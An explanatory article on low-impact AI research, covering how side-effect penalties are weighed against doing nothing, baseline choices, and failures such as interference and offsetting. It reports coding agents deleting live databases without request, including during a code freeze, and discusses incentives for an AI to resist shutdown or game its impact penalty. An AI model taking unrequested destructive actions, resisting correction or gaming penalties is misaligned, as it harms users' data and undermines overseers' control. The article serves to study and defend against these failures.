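# Low-impact AI and how a plan's side effects are scored against doing nothing

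## Why an AI might be told to change as little as possible

Low-impact AI is AI safety research that tries to limit the harm an AI system can do by limiting how much it changes the world. A *low-impact agent* is an AI meant to do its task while changing as little else as possible. ("Agent" covers any system that picks actions, from a warehouse robot to a program that writes and runs code.) It should avoid *side effects*, which are changes that a plan causes but that are not part of the task. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) give the everyday sense of the term, in which an action has low impact if it makes little difference to the world compared with what would otherwise have happened. Most proposals measure impact as a number and subtract it from the score for doing the task, so that a destructive plan ranks below a less destructive one. The usual point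 of comparison is the *null action*, the designated option of doing nothing.

### Goals that leave things out

In the standard example, described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

The reason is easiest to explain in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions. At each step the world is in some *state*, which includes details such as where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. The robot acts, the state changes, and the robot receives a *reward*, a number the designer has assigned to states and actions. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state the robot might meet, and a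 *plan* is one particular course of action from now on. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives in n steps is multiplied by 0.9 to the power n.

In a made-up example, delivering the box gives a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each step taken. The straight route breaks the vase but takes only 4 steps, so it is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The detour leaves the vase intact but takes 6 steps, so it is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.531. The robot therefore breaks the vase for a gain of 0.125, and it would do so however valuable the vase was, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase.

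The problem can arise without discounting or hurry. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk by Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes its example from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Soares treats the broom as a program with a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The broom's function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. That looks like a modest goal, since extra water earns no extra points.

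But the broom cannot be certain of the outcome, so it ranks plans by *expected value*, the average of the possible scores weighted by probability. If it stops at the brim, 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, the expected value is 0.999. There might be a leak, though, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If adding fifty more buckets raises the probability to 99.99%, that plan scores 0.9999, so the broom chooses it. Soares also lists a few of the terms Mickey would have included in the function had he thought of them: minus 10 if the workshop floods, minus 1,000,000 if someone dies, plus 0.2 if it's funny, and many more. Under that function, the fifty-bucket plan scores about minus 9, because it is certain to flood the workshop.

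The talk quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who makes the point more generally. When an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

How extreme an AI's plan is depends on what the AI is able to do. Suppose an AI is told to paint all cars pink. A weak one hires painters or runs a spray booth. A very capable one might release self-replicating machines that coat every car in a week and then keep replicating, since the goal doesn't cover what happens after the last car is painted. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) makes the same point about goals that sound even more innocent. Shutting down the whole internet is one way to filter the spam from an account, and killing a patient destroys her cancer cells. A weak system couldn't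 carry out such extreme plans, so years of good behaviour from weaker systems would be poor evidence of how a stronger one would pursue the same goal.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Today's software agents cause losses on a smaller scale. In April 2026, one deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in Tom's Hardware, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the database and its backups in 9 seconds with a single call to the company's cloud host, Railway. The agent had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.

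Skye Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. The volume also held the live data and its backups. A three-month-old backup survived, and Crane's team began rebuilding later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

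Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model. Railway's interface allowed one call to wipe a volume without confirmation, and the agent's access token carried broad permissions. It is also far from clear that a penalty on side effects would have saved the database. If the agent had predicted that only test data would be deleted, a penalty computed from that prediction would have been small. The case is good evidence that unrequested destruction happens in ordinary work, but it gives little support to any particular remedy.

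Nor was it a freak event. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses user reports of agents harming files. Deletion figures in 39% of them, and 42% involve harm outside the project the agent was working on, such as system files or passwords. Where the report makes clear whether the user could get the data back, 40% of the losses were unrecoverable, in whole or in part. (These are shares of reported accidents. They give no estimate of how often agents cause one.)

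### Why a list of forbidden effects runs out

The obvious fix is to penalise specific kinds of damage, but this does nothing about damage the designer hasn't listed. In the vase example, the designer could subtract 0.2 for a broken vase. If the robot hits the vase at step 2, the discounted penalty is 0.2 × 0.9², or 0.162, which lowers the straight route's score to about 0.494, so the detour wins. If the detour runs over somebody's laptop, it still wins, because there is no penalty for breaking laptops. Amodei and colleagues add the examples of shorted sockets and damaged walls, and doubt that a designer could identify and penalise every disruption of this kind.

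PocketOS is a small real example. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the agent's explanation, which quotes a rule in its instructions against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asks. Git is the program developers use to keep versions of their code. The rule was aimed at the harm coding tools usually do, but the agent did worse harm with a deletion made through the cloud host. The agent still described the deletion as a violation. A model's explanation after the fact is doubtful evidence of why it acted, but the rule as worded clearly covered only git commands.

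The gaps in a list of prohibited side effects widen as the AI becomes more capable. Each new ability brings effects that nobody has yet thought to prohibit, and anything left off the list is allowed by default. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a designer who adds "and don't kill anyone" to the goal, then has to add a clause about imprisoning people, then others about lost happiness and lost liberty.

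A ban on all irreversible actions has the opposite fault, because it also forbids those a task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that can cross a room without breaking a vase by taking slightly longer, but cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. The ban would stop it from making the omelette, however much someone wanted one. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to penalize disruption, with the penalty set so that the robot will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

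Telling an AI system in words to leave things alone doesn't work dependably. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent when, by his account, it deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", a period in which it was supposed to make no changes to the live system (Fortune, 2025). Low-impact proposals instead change the score a system uses to rank its plans, so that a destructive plan ranks below the alternatives.

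### The low-impact hypothesis

The field rests on the conjecture that "make few changes" may be simpler to state, or easier for a machine to learn, than "make no bad changes". The size of a change might depend mostly on how the world works, while whether it is bad depends on human values, which are complicated and have many exceptions that people notice only when someone ignores them. If so, a designer could get much of the safety of a complete account of human values without writing one.

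*Concrete Problems* argues that making few changes should limit harm because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves. A vase, for example, stands on a table because somebody put it there. A disruption chosen without regard to anyone's preferences is therefore more likely to make things worse than better, so side effects should be negative on average. Some side effects are welcome, and Amodei and colleagues concede that there is no need to avoid one that everybody likes. A low-impact agent would give up some of these benefits to avoid accidental damage.

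*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that side effects are more alike across tasks than the tasks themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture. It is therefore reasonable to look for one general solution, and it may be possible to learn a penalty for side effects from many tasks and apply it to new ones. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments by Leike and colleagues, also calls for a general heuristic against side effects instead of an explicit list of constraints.

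People who accept the hypothesis still disagree about whether to define impact explicitly or train a system to recognise it. One argument for training is that a system could learn to recognise big changes even if it cannot learn which changes are important to people. If 1% of big changes are important, the system can at least treat every big change as having a 1% chance of being important, and flag it to a human or avoid it accordingly. Any system that can learn to recognise big changes can do this, so nobody has to write the definition by hand. People who prefer an explicit definition reply that a learned concept may fail where it is needed, on plans unlike anything in the training data, and that engineers can examine a definition beforehand in a way that they cannot examine a trained habit.

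Naiff and Goel connect the hope to Eliezer Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, a thought experiment about getting an AI to place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate *and do nothing else*. Making such strawberries would require technology far beyond anything that exists, but low-impact research concerns the requirement to do nothing else. The research is appealing because that requirement might be much easier to specify than the full range of human values, although Naiff and Goel think a meaningful measure of impact has to reflect which changes people care about.

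### Where the idea came from

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a post called *The mathematics of reduced impact* on an online forum, asking readers for help with the mathematics of the idea. He argued that for anyone facing a superintelligent AI, the AI's goal is the most important fact to know. If it is going to cover the universe in paperclips, for example, it hardly matters who wins the next election. Conversely, he reasoned, if an AI has *reduced* impact, its goal should not be especially important to know, and a world without the AI should look much like the world with it.

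He illustrated this with an AI that gains from each paperclip up to a thousand and nothing from any more, operating freely in an open factory. He would set a penalty for changing the world against that limited gain, hoping that the best plan would then be to make some paperclips and stop. Readers objected at once. One predicted that an AI with a huge penalty to minimise would exert enormous power just to keep the world on the course it would have taken without the AI.

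Armstrong continued this work in further posts and then in the paper with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, which gathers several candidate definitions and examines how to get useful work out of a low-impact AI. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, worked on the same design under the name "low-impact agent" and came up with the pink cars example. In 2016, *Concrete Problems*, which cites Armstrong's 2012 post, introduced the question to machine learning researchers as one they could study with experiments. One result is the work of Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind.

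Armstrong wanted reduced impact partly because it "gives us time to correct errors", which presupposes an AI that people can still correct. This property is called *corrigibility*. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, such as changing it or shutting it down, despite a rational agent's default incentives to resist. The broom shows where these incentives come from. If Mickey halts it halfway, the cauldron stays unfilled and the score is 0, so even if the broom has no fear of being switched off, a plan that keeps Mickey away from the switch has a higher expected value than one that lets him reach it. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a safety target that avoids having to specify all of human value, which is also the attraction of low impact.

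## How a plan's score is computed and where doing nothing ranks

Armstrong and Levinstein put the trade-off between doing a task and leaving the world alone into one formula:

U = u − μR

The *task value* u measures how well a plan does the assigned task, and the *impact score* R measures how much the plan changes the world. The *net score* is U = u − μR, where the *weight* μ (the Greek letter mu) sets how heavily that change counts against the plan. The AI carries out the plan with the highest net score. For instance, a plan with a task value of 0.8 and an impact score of 0.3 has a net score of 0.5 at a weight of 1 and 0.2 at a weight of 2.

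The size of a weight means little by itself, because the weight also converts units. If an engineer rescales impact so that 0.3 becomes 300, they must divide the weight by 1,000 to keep the same ranking. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, list this conversion among the reasons to choose the weight carefully.

### What goes into the impact score

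To compute R, a designer needs a *baseline* to compare the plan's result with. The baseline is a state or course of events, such as the world as the AI found it or the world in which the AI did nothing. The designer also needs a *deviation measure*, the rule that turns the difference between result and baseline into a number. Krakovna and colleagues choose the two separately, because some kinds of bad behaviour come from the baseline and others from the deviation measure. Lindner and colleagues treat the weight as a third choice. Naiff and Goel add the AI's model of the world, because the AI has to rank plans before it carries any out, so R is a forecast.

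All four matter in the vase example. Suppose the baseline is the robot standing still, which leaves the vase whole, and the deviation measure gives 1 point for each broken object. If the robot's model gives a 90% chance that the straight route breaks the vase, then R is 0.9 for that route and 0 for the detour. The straight route is worth 0.125 more in task value, so any weight above about 0.14 makes the robot take the detour. Now suppose the robot misjudges the width of its box and puts the chance at 1%. R falls to 0.01, and the weight would have to exceed 12.5 to make the robot take the detour. A weight that high would rule out much useful work.

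The AI calculates R with its own probability module. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that a change to that module, or even to how the AI processes inputs before they reach it, might change what counts as impact.

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward at each step. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from each reward, equal to the deviation multiplied by the weight β. Suppose an agent's distance from the baseline is 0.4 after each of its first three steps and 0.1 after the fourth. If each step is penalized for the full distance, the total is 1.3 before weighting, although the agent finishes only 0.1 from the baseline. *All's Well That Ends Well*, a 2022 workshop paper, studies penalties whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. Penalizing each step for the change in distance achieves this. In the example, the total becomes 0.4 + 0 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.1, ignoring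 discounting. The drawback is that temporary damage adds nothing to the total if the agent repairs it before the end.

### Doing nothing against three other plans

When the baseline is doing nothing, the null plan has an impact score of exactly 0, because there is no difference between a course of events and itself. This is true of any sensible deviation measure, and of plenty of bad ones. The null plan's net score is then just its task value, which is usually 0, and it stays the same at every weight. (Armstrong and Levinstein compare with a world where nobody managed to switch the AI on. An AI that is on but idle could still affect people who knew about it, so they suggest sealing it in a box where nobody can see that it is active.)

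Any other plan's score equals the null plan's score plus the plan's gain in task value over doing nothing, minus its weighted impact, μR. The plan ranks below doing nothing if μR is larger than that gain.

The table below lists four invented plans. The careful plan does most of the task with little disturbance. The hasty plan finishes the task but causes more disturbance, and the catastrophic plan also finishes it but does enormous damage to everything else.

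| Plan | u | R | U at μ = 0.2 | U at μ = 1 | U at μ = 5 | U at μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Hasty | 1 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.6 | −1 | −3 |
| Catastrophic | 1 | 10 | −1 | −9 | −49 | −99 |

The careful plan scores highest at weights of 1 and 5 but not at 0.2 or 10. It beats the null plan when 0.9 − 0.1μ is more than 0, which means μ is below 9. It beats the hasty plan when 0.9 − 0.1μ is more than 1 − 0.4μ, which means μ is above 1/3. So the AI chooses the careful plan for weights between 1/3 and 9, the null plan above 9 and the hasty plan below 1/3. The catastrophic plan can't win at any positive weight, because the hasty plan does the task equally well with less impact. At a weight of 0, the hasty and catastrophic plans tie.

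Both ends of the range follow from a rule that TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, proves for any two plans. The more ambitious plan overtakes the more modest one when the weight falls below the extra task value divided by the extra impact. (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner. His post divides impact by an allowance instead of multiplying it by a weight, so the figures here turn his upside down.)

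He explains the rule with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. Someone who values an hour at $10 should mow the lawn and go home. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but choosing it over the lawn adds only $25 for three more hours, or about $8.33 an hour.

At a weight of 2, the hasty plan has a net score of 0.2, so it beats doing nothing but loses to the careful plan, which scores 0.7. If the AI hadn't found the careful plan, the hasty one would win at every weight below 2.5. So whether a given weight is safe depends partly on which other plans the AI can find.

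### The weight above which the null plan always wins

A plan beats doing nothing only if its gain is greater than μR. Dividing both sides by R turns this into a condition on the weight: μ has to be less than the plan's gain divided by its impact. That ratio is 9 for the careful plan, 2.5 for the hasty one and 0.1 for the catastrophic one. Above the largest of these ratios, no plan can beat doing nothing. In symbols, the threshold weight is

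μ* = the maximum of (u − u₀) / R over all the other plans,

where u₀ is the task value of the null plan. Here μ* is 9. As the weight comes down from above, the first plan to beat doing nothing is the one with the best ratio of gain to impact.

An exception is a plan with some gain and an impact score of 0, which beats the null plan at every weight. This is fine if the plan really is harmless. But if it only seems harmless because the deviation measure leaves out the damage it does, raising the weight won't help, since a large weight protects only against effects that are counted in R.

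There may also be no threshold if the AI has infinitely many plans to choose from. Suppose there are plans with every level of impact, however small, and task value is the square root of impact. A plan with an impact of 0.0001 has a task value of 0.01, so its ratio of task value to impact is 100. At an impact of 0.000001 the ratio is 1,000, and it keeps growing as impact shrinks, so for every weight there is some plan that beats doing nothing. TurnTrout rules this out by assuming a finite number of plans.

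### Why task value needs a ceiling

The catastrophic plan could have a task value of 1,000 if the AI earned points for every extra paperclip and the plan filled a continent with factories. With the rest of the table unchanged, the plan's ratio of gain to impact would be 100, so the threshold weight would rise from 9 to 100.

The AI never chooses the careful plan, whatever the weight. It chooses the catastrophic plan at any weight below 100 and the null plan at any weight above 100. At a weight of 5, which was well within the safe range before, the careful plan still scores 0.4, but the catastrophic plan scores 950. The careful plan doesn't overtake the catastrophic plan until the weight reaches about 101, and at any weight above 9 it scores worse than doing nothing.

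This is why Armstrong and Levinstein want u to be bounded and values near its maximum to be fairly easy to reach, while they put no bound on R. The bound limits how much u a catastrophic plan can gain. If u can't go above 1, a plan with an impact of 10 beats doing nothing only when the weight on impact is below 0.1. Making high values of u easy to reach limits the catastrophic plan's advantage over a careful one. The careful plan already reaches 0.9, so the catastrophic plan adds at most 0.1 to u while having 9.9 more impact, and it could beat the careful plan only at weights below about 0.01. If the careful plan reached only 0.2, that threshold would rise to about 0.08.

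A ceiling on utility isn't enough without an impact penalty. The enchanted broom's utility had a ceiling of 1, and the broom still flooded the workshop for a gain of 0.0009. If the flood adds 5 to the impact score, any penalty weight above 0.00018 outweighs that gain and stops the flood.

In a comment under TurnTrout's post, Donald Hobson objected that the AI might find a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The penalty's weight would have to exceed 10⁹⁵⁰ for such a plan to rank below doing nothing. TurnTrout replied that utility in his setup lies between 0 and 1. That answers Hobson's objection, but only if designers keep utility within those bounds.

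### Turning the weight down

A designer who doesn't know the right weight could start with one so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. This works well for the original four plans. If the designer starts at 16 and halves the weight each time, the AI does nothing at 16 and chooses the careful plan at 8.

Armstrong and Levinstein don't think the procedure is especially safe. They write that a designer might take a million steps through weights at which the AI does nothing, and then the next step might skip the safe range and land in a dangerous one.

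This happens when the useful plan has almost as much measured impact as the catastrophic one. For example, without the hasty plan, and with the catastrophic plan's task value back at 1, the deviation measure might give the careful plan an impact of 8.9 instead of 0.1. The careful plan then scores highest only for weights between about 0.091 and 0.101. A designer who starts at 1 and keeps halving will try 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and see the AI do nothing each time. At 0.0625 the careful plan scores about 0.344 and the catastrophic plan 0.375, so the AI switches from doing nothing to the catastrophic plan in one step, with no warning in its earlier behaviour. If the careful plan's impact is 9 or more, no weight makes it score highest.

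Armstrong and Levinstein argue that useful work may get a high impact score because, if people can tell that the AI did something, the news may spread and affect later AI development, economic policy or even philosophy. An AI that predicts all this may find no useful plan with a low score, and would then have to either do nothing or have a large impact. They regard this as the central failure of the procedure, and smaller steps don't fix it.

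Lindner and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever small causes have large effects. If almost any action changes the weather, and so moves the world far from the baseline, the AI stays idle until the penalty's weight is very low. By then the penalty may be too weak to prevent serious damage. They also doubt that other common ways of tuning the weight would work better than fixed steps.

Someone also has to judge when to stop. Naiff and Goel point out that the AI may foresee long-term effects of a plan that its operators can't, so the operators might leave the safe range without realizing it.

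TurnTrout is more hopeful and argues that the jump can't happen under certain conditions. Suppose that u lies between 0 and 1, reasonable plans have an impact of at most I, and every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10I. Suppose also that the best reasonable plan is worth 0.3 more than the worst.

- A catastrophe gains at most 1 over doing nothing, so it can't win until the weight falls below 1/(10I), or 0.1/I.
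- The best reasonable plan beats everything worse than reasonable once the weight falls below 0.3/I, because its extra task value is then greater than its weighted impact.

The AI therefore starts doing acceptable work at a weight at least three times as high as any at which a catastrophe could score highest. A designer who lowers the weight by a factor of less than 3 at each step can't skip the weights in between. If the worst reasonable plan is worth 0.4, the margin grows to a factor of 4.5, because a catastrophe then has to outscore that plan too.

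The margin is relative, so it doesn't provide a safe starting allowance. TurnTrout suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip. If that impact is 0.001, the starting weight is 1,000, and a plan that raises task value from 0 to 1 can have no more impact than making one paperclip.

This does answer Armstrong and Levinstein, but it assumes away the hardest part of their worry, which is that useful work might have a high impact score. The argument starts from a measure that scores every catastrophe ten times higher than the useful work. The theorem identifies the ratio a designer would have to justify, though TurnTrout concedes that the case for any such ratio will be informal.

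The published experiments are little help with setting a weight in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each of their small grid worlds, and kept the one with the highest average performance. They measured performance by what the designer actually wanted, including safe behaviour, and the agent never saw this measure. They also used a perfect model of the environment to calculate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but outside a simulation, a designer would have to find the weight without a complete test of safe behaviour, and each bad setting could do real damage.

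Sometimes no penalty weight works well. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions give the same output, but one releases a tonne of poison and the other releases two tonnes of oxygen. The poisonous reaction has the lower impact score, so it ranks above the harmless one at every positive weight. With a high enough weight, the AI closes the plant, and with any lower weight, it risks releasing the poison. This happens because the deviation measure treats a kilogram of oxygen like a kilogram of poison.

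### Penalties that grow without limit

An AI that is unsure what its plan will do can use an average for R, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. This average becomes infinite if the penalty grows faster than the probability shrinks. Suppose the AI considers an endless series of possible accidents with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and impacts of 3, 9, 27 and so on. They add 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on to the average, so the total is infinite and the least likely accidents contribute the most. If the impacts instead started at 1.5 and each was 1.5 times the one before, the contributions would shrink and add up to 3.

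If every plan except the null plan has an infinite impact score, the AI does nothing at any positive weight on impact. The result is worse if the null plan's score isn't 0. Suppose the score still counts the effects of the AI's earlier work, and that work has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing an impact of 10¹⁵, for an expected impact of 1,000. At a weight of 1, a precaution that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth 100, whereas completing the whole task is worth at most 1. The AI would put all its effort into precautions. It would even take one as disruptive as the catastrophic plan, because that adds an impact of only 10 while removing 100.

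Even an ordinary-looking formula can have this fault. For example, it might contain a fraction whose denominator comes close to 0 in some unlikely situation. The fault may not affect behaviour at first, because a weak system might never evaluate such unlikely situations. As the system becomes more capable, it may start to evaluate them, and its behaviour could then change sharply even though nobody has changed the weight.

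A ceiling on R would prevent this, but it would also make the penalty for gambling small. With a ceiling of 10 and a weight of 1, a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying everything adds only 0.01 to a plan's penalty, less than the 0.1 of task value that the hasty plan gains over the careful one. A safer design would let R keep rising with the damage, but slowly enough that very unlikely outcomes don't dominate the average.

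### A penalty or a hard limit

Instead of subtracting impact from task value, a designer could set a limit on R and let the AI pick the best plan within it. A limit works even in the case where no weight did. If the catastrophic plan is worth 1,000, a limit of 0.2 still excludes it along with the hasty plan, so the AI picks the careful one. Hobson preferred a constraint to a scaling factor for this reason.

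But a limit on impact ignores what the impact is for. Krakovna and colleagues' omelette example showed this for an outright ban, and it is also true of a looser limit. Suppose breaking a vase and breaking eggs for an omelette each have an impact of 0.5, but breaking the vase gains the robot 0.125 while the omelette is worth 1. A limit forbids both if it is below 0.5 and otherwise allows both. A penalty saves the vase if its weight is above 0.25 and allows the omelette if its weight is below 2, so any weight in between does what people would want.

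A limit also gives the AI no reason to stay well below it. In the original table, the hasty plan ranks first under any limit from 0.4 up to 10, although its task value is only 0.1 higher than the careful plan's and its impact is four times as large. At a limit of 10 or more, the catastrophic plan is also allowed, and it ties with the hasty plan on task value.

Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty weight can stand for an implied limit. For example, the AI picks the careful plan either at a weight of 1 or under a limit of 0.1. TurnTrout proves that any plan chosen at some weight is also chosen under some limit, but some plans are chosen under a limit and at no weight. The careful plan is one of these when the catastrophic plan is worth 1,000. He still favours the penalty when task values are bounded, because it tends to let a designer relax the setting further before the AI picks a catastrophic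 plan.

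## What "doing nothing" means and why it is the reference point

Suppose three vases break while a robot works in a building, and two of them would have broken even if the robot had stood still. If the baseline is doing nothing, the robot's impact score counts only one vase, because the other two also break in the baseline. The main argument for using the null action as the reference point is that the score leaves out events that would have happened anyway.

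The null action is also always available, and a designer can specify it without defining what people value. Comparing the world with how it ought to be would require that definition, which low-impact research tries to do without.

The default course of events may be bad. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that bad default outcomes don't count as side effects, because the AI doesn't cause them. A commenter on Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (published under the name Vika, 2020) asked whether the baseline should include a value judgement, so that an AI would depart from a terrible default but be penalised for departing from a good one. Krakovna replied that if an AI is never deployed and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the AI's impact.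 Specifying what should happen instead of the default usually requires human input for each new environment.

A rescue robot that does nothing while a swimmer drowns has an impact score of 0, because impact is measured against doing nothing. If designers want it to dive in, they have to make the rescue count towards the task value. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise says that this field uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging how well an agent performs.

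### Four baselines

"Doing nothing" can mean several things. Suppose a family switches on a kitchen robot at 9:00, with a sandwich on the table. A child eats the sandwich at 9:10. The robot breaks a cup at 9:20 and moves a chair just before 9:30. Which of these changes count as the robot's impact at 9:30 depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Point of comparison | Differences at 9:30 |
|---|---|---|
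| Starting state | The kitchen at 9:00 | Sandwich, cup, chair |
| Never switched on | The kitchen at 9:30 with the robot off all along | Cup, chair, and anything people did because the robot was on |
| Inaction from the start | The kitchen at 9:30 with the robot on but idle since 9:00 | Cup, chair |
| Stepwise inaction | The kitchen at 9:30 if the robot had skipped only its latest action | Chair |

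The starting state is the easiest baseline to compute, since the robot only has to remember what the kitchen looked like. But it differs from doing nothing because it also counts changes made by other people against the robot, so the robot is penalized when someone else eats a sandwich.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the AI's start signal along a wire that passes through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of blocking the signal. This makes a world in which the AI doesn't run a real possibility. They write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X for the event that it doesn't. The AI then compares its predictions for the world given X with its predictions given ¬X. The designers can make the AI almost certain to start, with only a one-in-a-million chance of a blocked signal, without affecting the comparison, because the AI assumes that ¬X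 happened when it makes its predictions given ¬X.

If the signal failed, the designers would probably try again, so the baseline would contain the same AI doing the same work a few minutes late. The comparison would then miss much of the AI's impact, as it would if a backup AI were ready to take over. Armstrong and Levinstein point to methods for making the AI disregard such second attempts, but leave the details to other work. They also note that a designer might prefer to ask what X *causes*, not what it is evidence for. For example, if a power cut is the most likely reason for a blocked signal, then the world given ¬X is a world with power cuts, and having electricity would be counted as part of the AI's impact.

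Under inaction from the start, the AI stays on but takes the null action at every step, so the wire isn't needed. This is easy to simulate when the environment has a null action. Outside a simulation, the AI has to keep track of a world that nobody can observe and that differs more from the real one over time.

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) and his co-authors introduced stepwise inaction, which resets the baseline at each step. The new baseline is what would have happened if the AI had skipped only its latest action. The broken cup counted against the robot at 9:20, when the robot broke it, but not afterward, because later baselines start with the cup already broken.

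### The sushi on the conveyor belt

The starting-state baseline gives an AI a reason for *interference*, which means lowering its impact score by stopping changes that would have happened without it. In the kitchen, taking the sandwich away from the child would leave the world closer to how it was at 9:00.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues turn this into a precise test. They set the task reward to 0, so the agent can gain only by improving its impact score, and check whether doing nothing is still the best policy. If another policy scores higher from the starting point, the penalty gives the agent an incentive to interfere. Suppose the baseline is the starting state and the penalty is 1 if the sandwich is gone. Doing nothing scores −1, because the child eats the sandwich, and hiding it scores 0, so this baseline fails the test. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the sandwich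 is gone in the baseline too, so doing nothing scores 0 and no plan can do better.

Krakovna and colleagues had looked for this behaviour in their earlier experiments on stepwise relative reachability. In the Sushi environment, an agent on a small grid has to reach a goal square. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. On its way to the goal, the agent can leave the sushi alone or step into its square and push it off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps and earn 50 points for reaching the goal.

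The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow from each action in each state, and corrects the estimates as it gains experience. Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, or complete runs of the task. The agent explored by acting at random, at first all the time, then less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers scored the last 100 episodes on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds, meaning 20 repetitions with different chance events. They used the same procedure for all their grids and chose each penalty's weight by grid search, the trial of eight values described earlier.

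They combined each baseline with three deviation measures:

- *unreachability*, which depends on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state;
- *relative reachability*, which counts the states the agent can no longer reach;
- *attainable utility*, which tracks how much of various rewards the agent could still obtain.

With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 because the agent removed the sushi. With either inaction baseline, every measure scored close to 1. The starting-state baseline made the agent behave worse than it would have with no penalty. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no preference between the routes and usually happened to leave the sushi alone.

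Unreachability with the starting-state baseline produced no interference, but only because of a quirk of the grid. The agent can never restore the exact starting arrangement, so the penalty stays at its maximum whatever the agent does and doesn't affect its choice. Krakovna called this an artifact of the environment on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. In a kitchen where the robot could restore the starting state by saving the sandwich, the same penalty would give it a reason to save it.

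The 2020 paper contains a cleaner test. Its agents received a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and in its version of Sushi the agent has to take a longer route to interfere. Without a baseline, the agent interfered once per episode on average. When Krakovna and colleagues used a do-nothing baseline to screen out tasks that would become impossible anyway, it never interfered. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, the averages were 0.64 without the baseline and 0.05 with it. Only the baseline changed between the two conditions, so it must account for the difference.

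Krakovna and colleagues also prove that their baseline removes the incentive to interfere, but the proof covers only deterministic environments, in which the same action always has the same result. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that a person will come in and eat the sushi, and the baseline is the average over both possibilities, in which 90% of a dish survives. If the person comes in, letting them eat leaves the world 0.9 away from that average, while snatching the dish away leaves it only 0.1 away, so this baseline favors snatching it. Krakovna would rather compare with the specific course of events in which this person came in. A researcher can do that in a simulation by reusing the random seed, but the real world has no seed to reuse.

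### Putting the vase back on the belt

Using inaction from the start as the baseline introduces another fault called *offsetting*, in which the AI undoes or cancels the results of its own task to return to that baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' Vase environment, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking it off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. A sensible agent would take the vase off and stay put. But the vase breaks in the baseline, so saving it counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty at every remaining step.

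Suppose the weighted penalty for a saved vase is 0.5 points per step and 15 steps remain. An agent that leaves the vase alone loses 7.5 points. If it instead takes 3 steps to put the vase back and let it break, it loses only 1.5 points and keeps the 50 it has already collected. An agent that maximises its total will therefore rescue the vase and then let it break.

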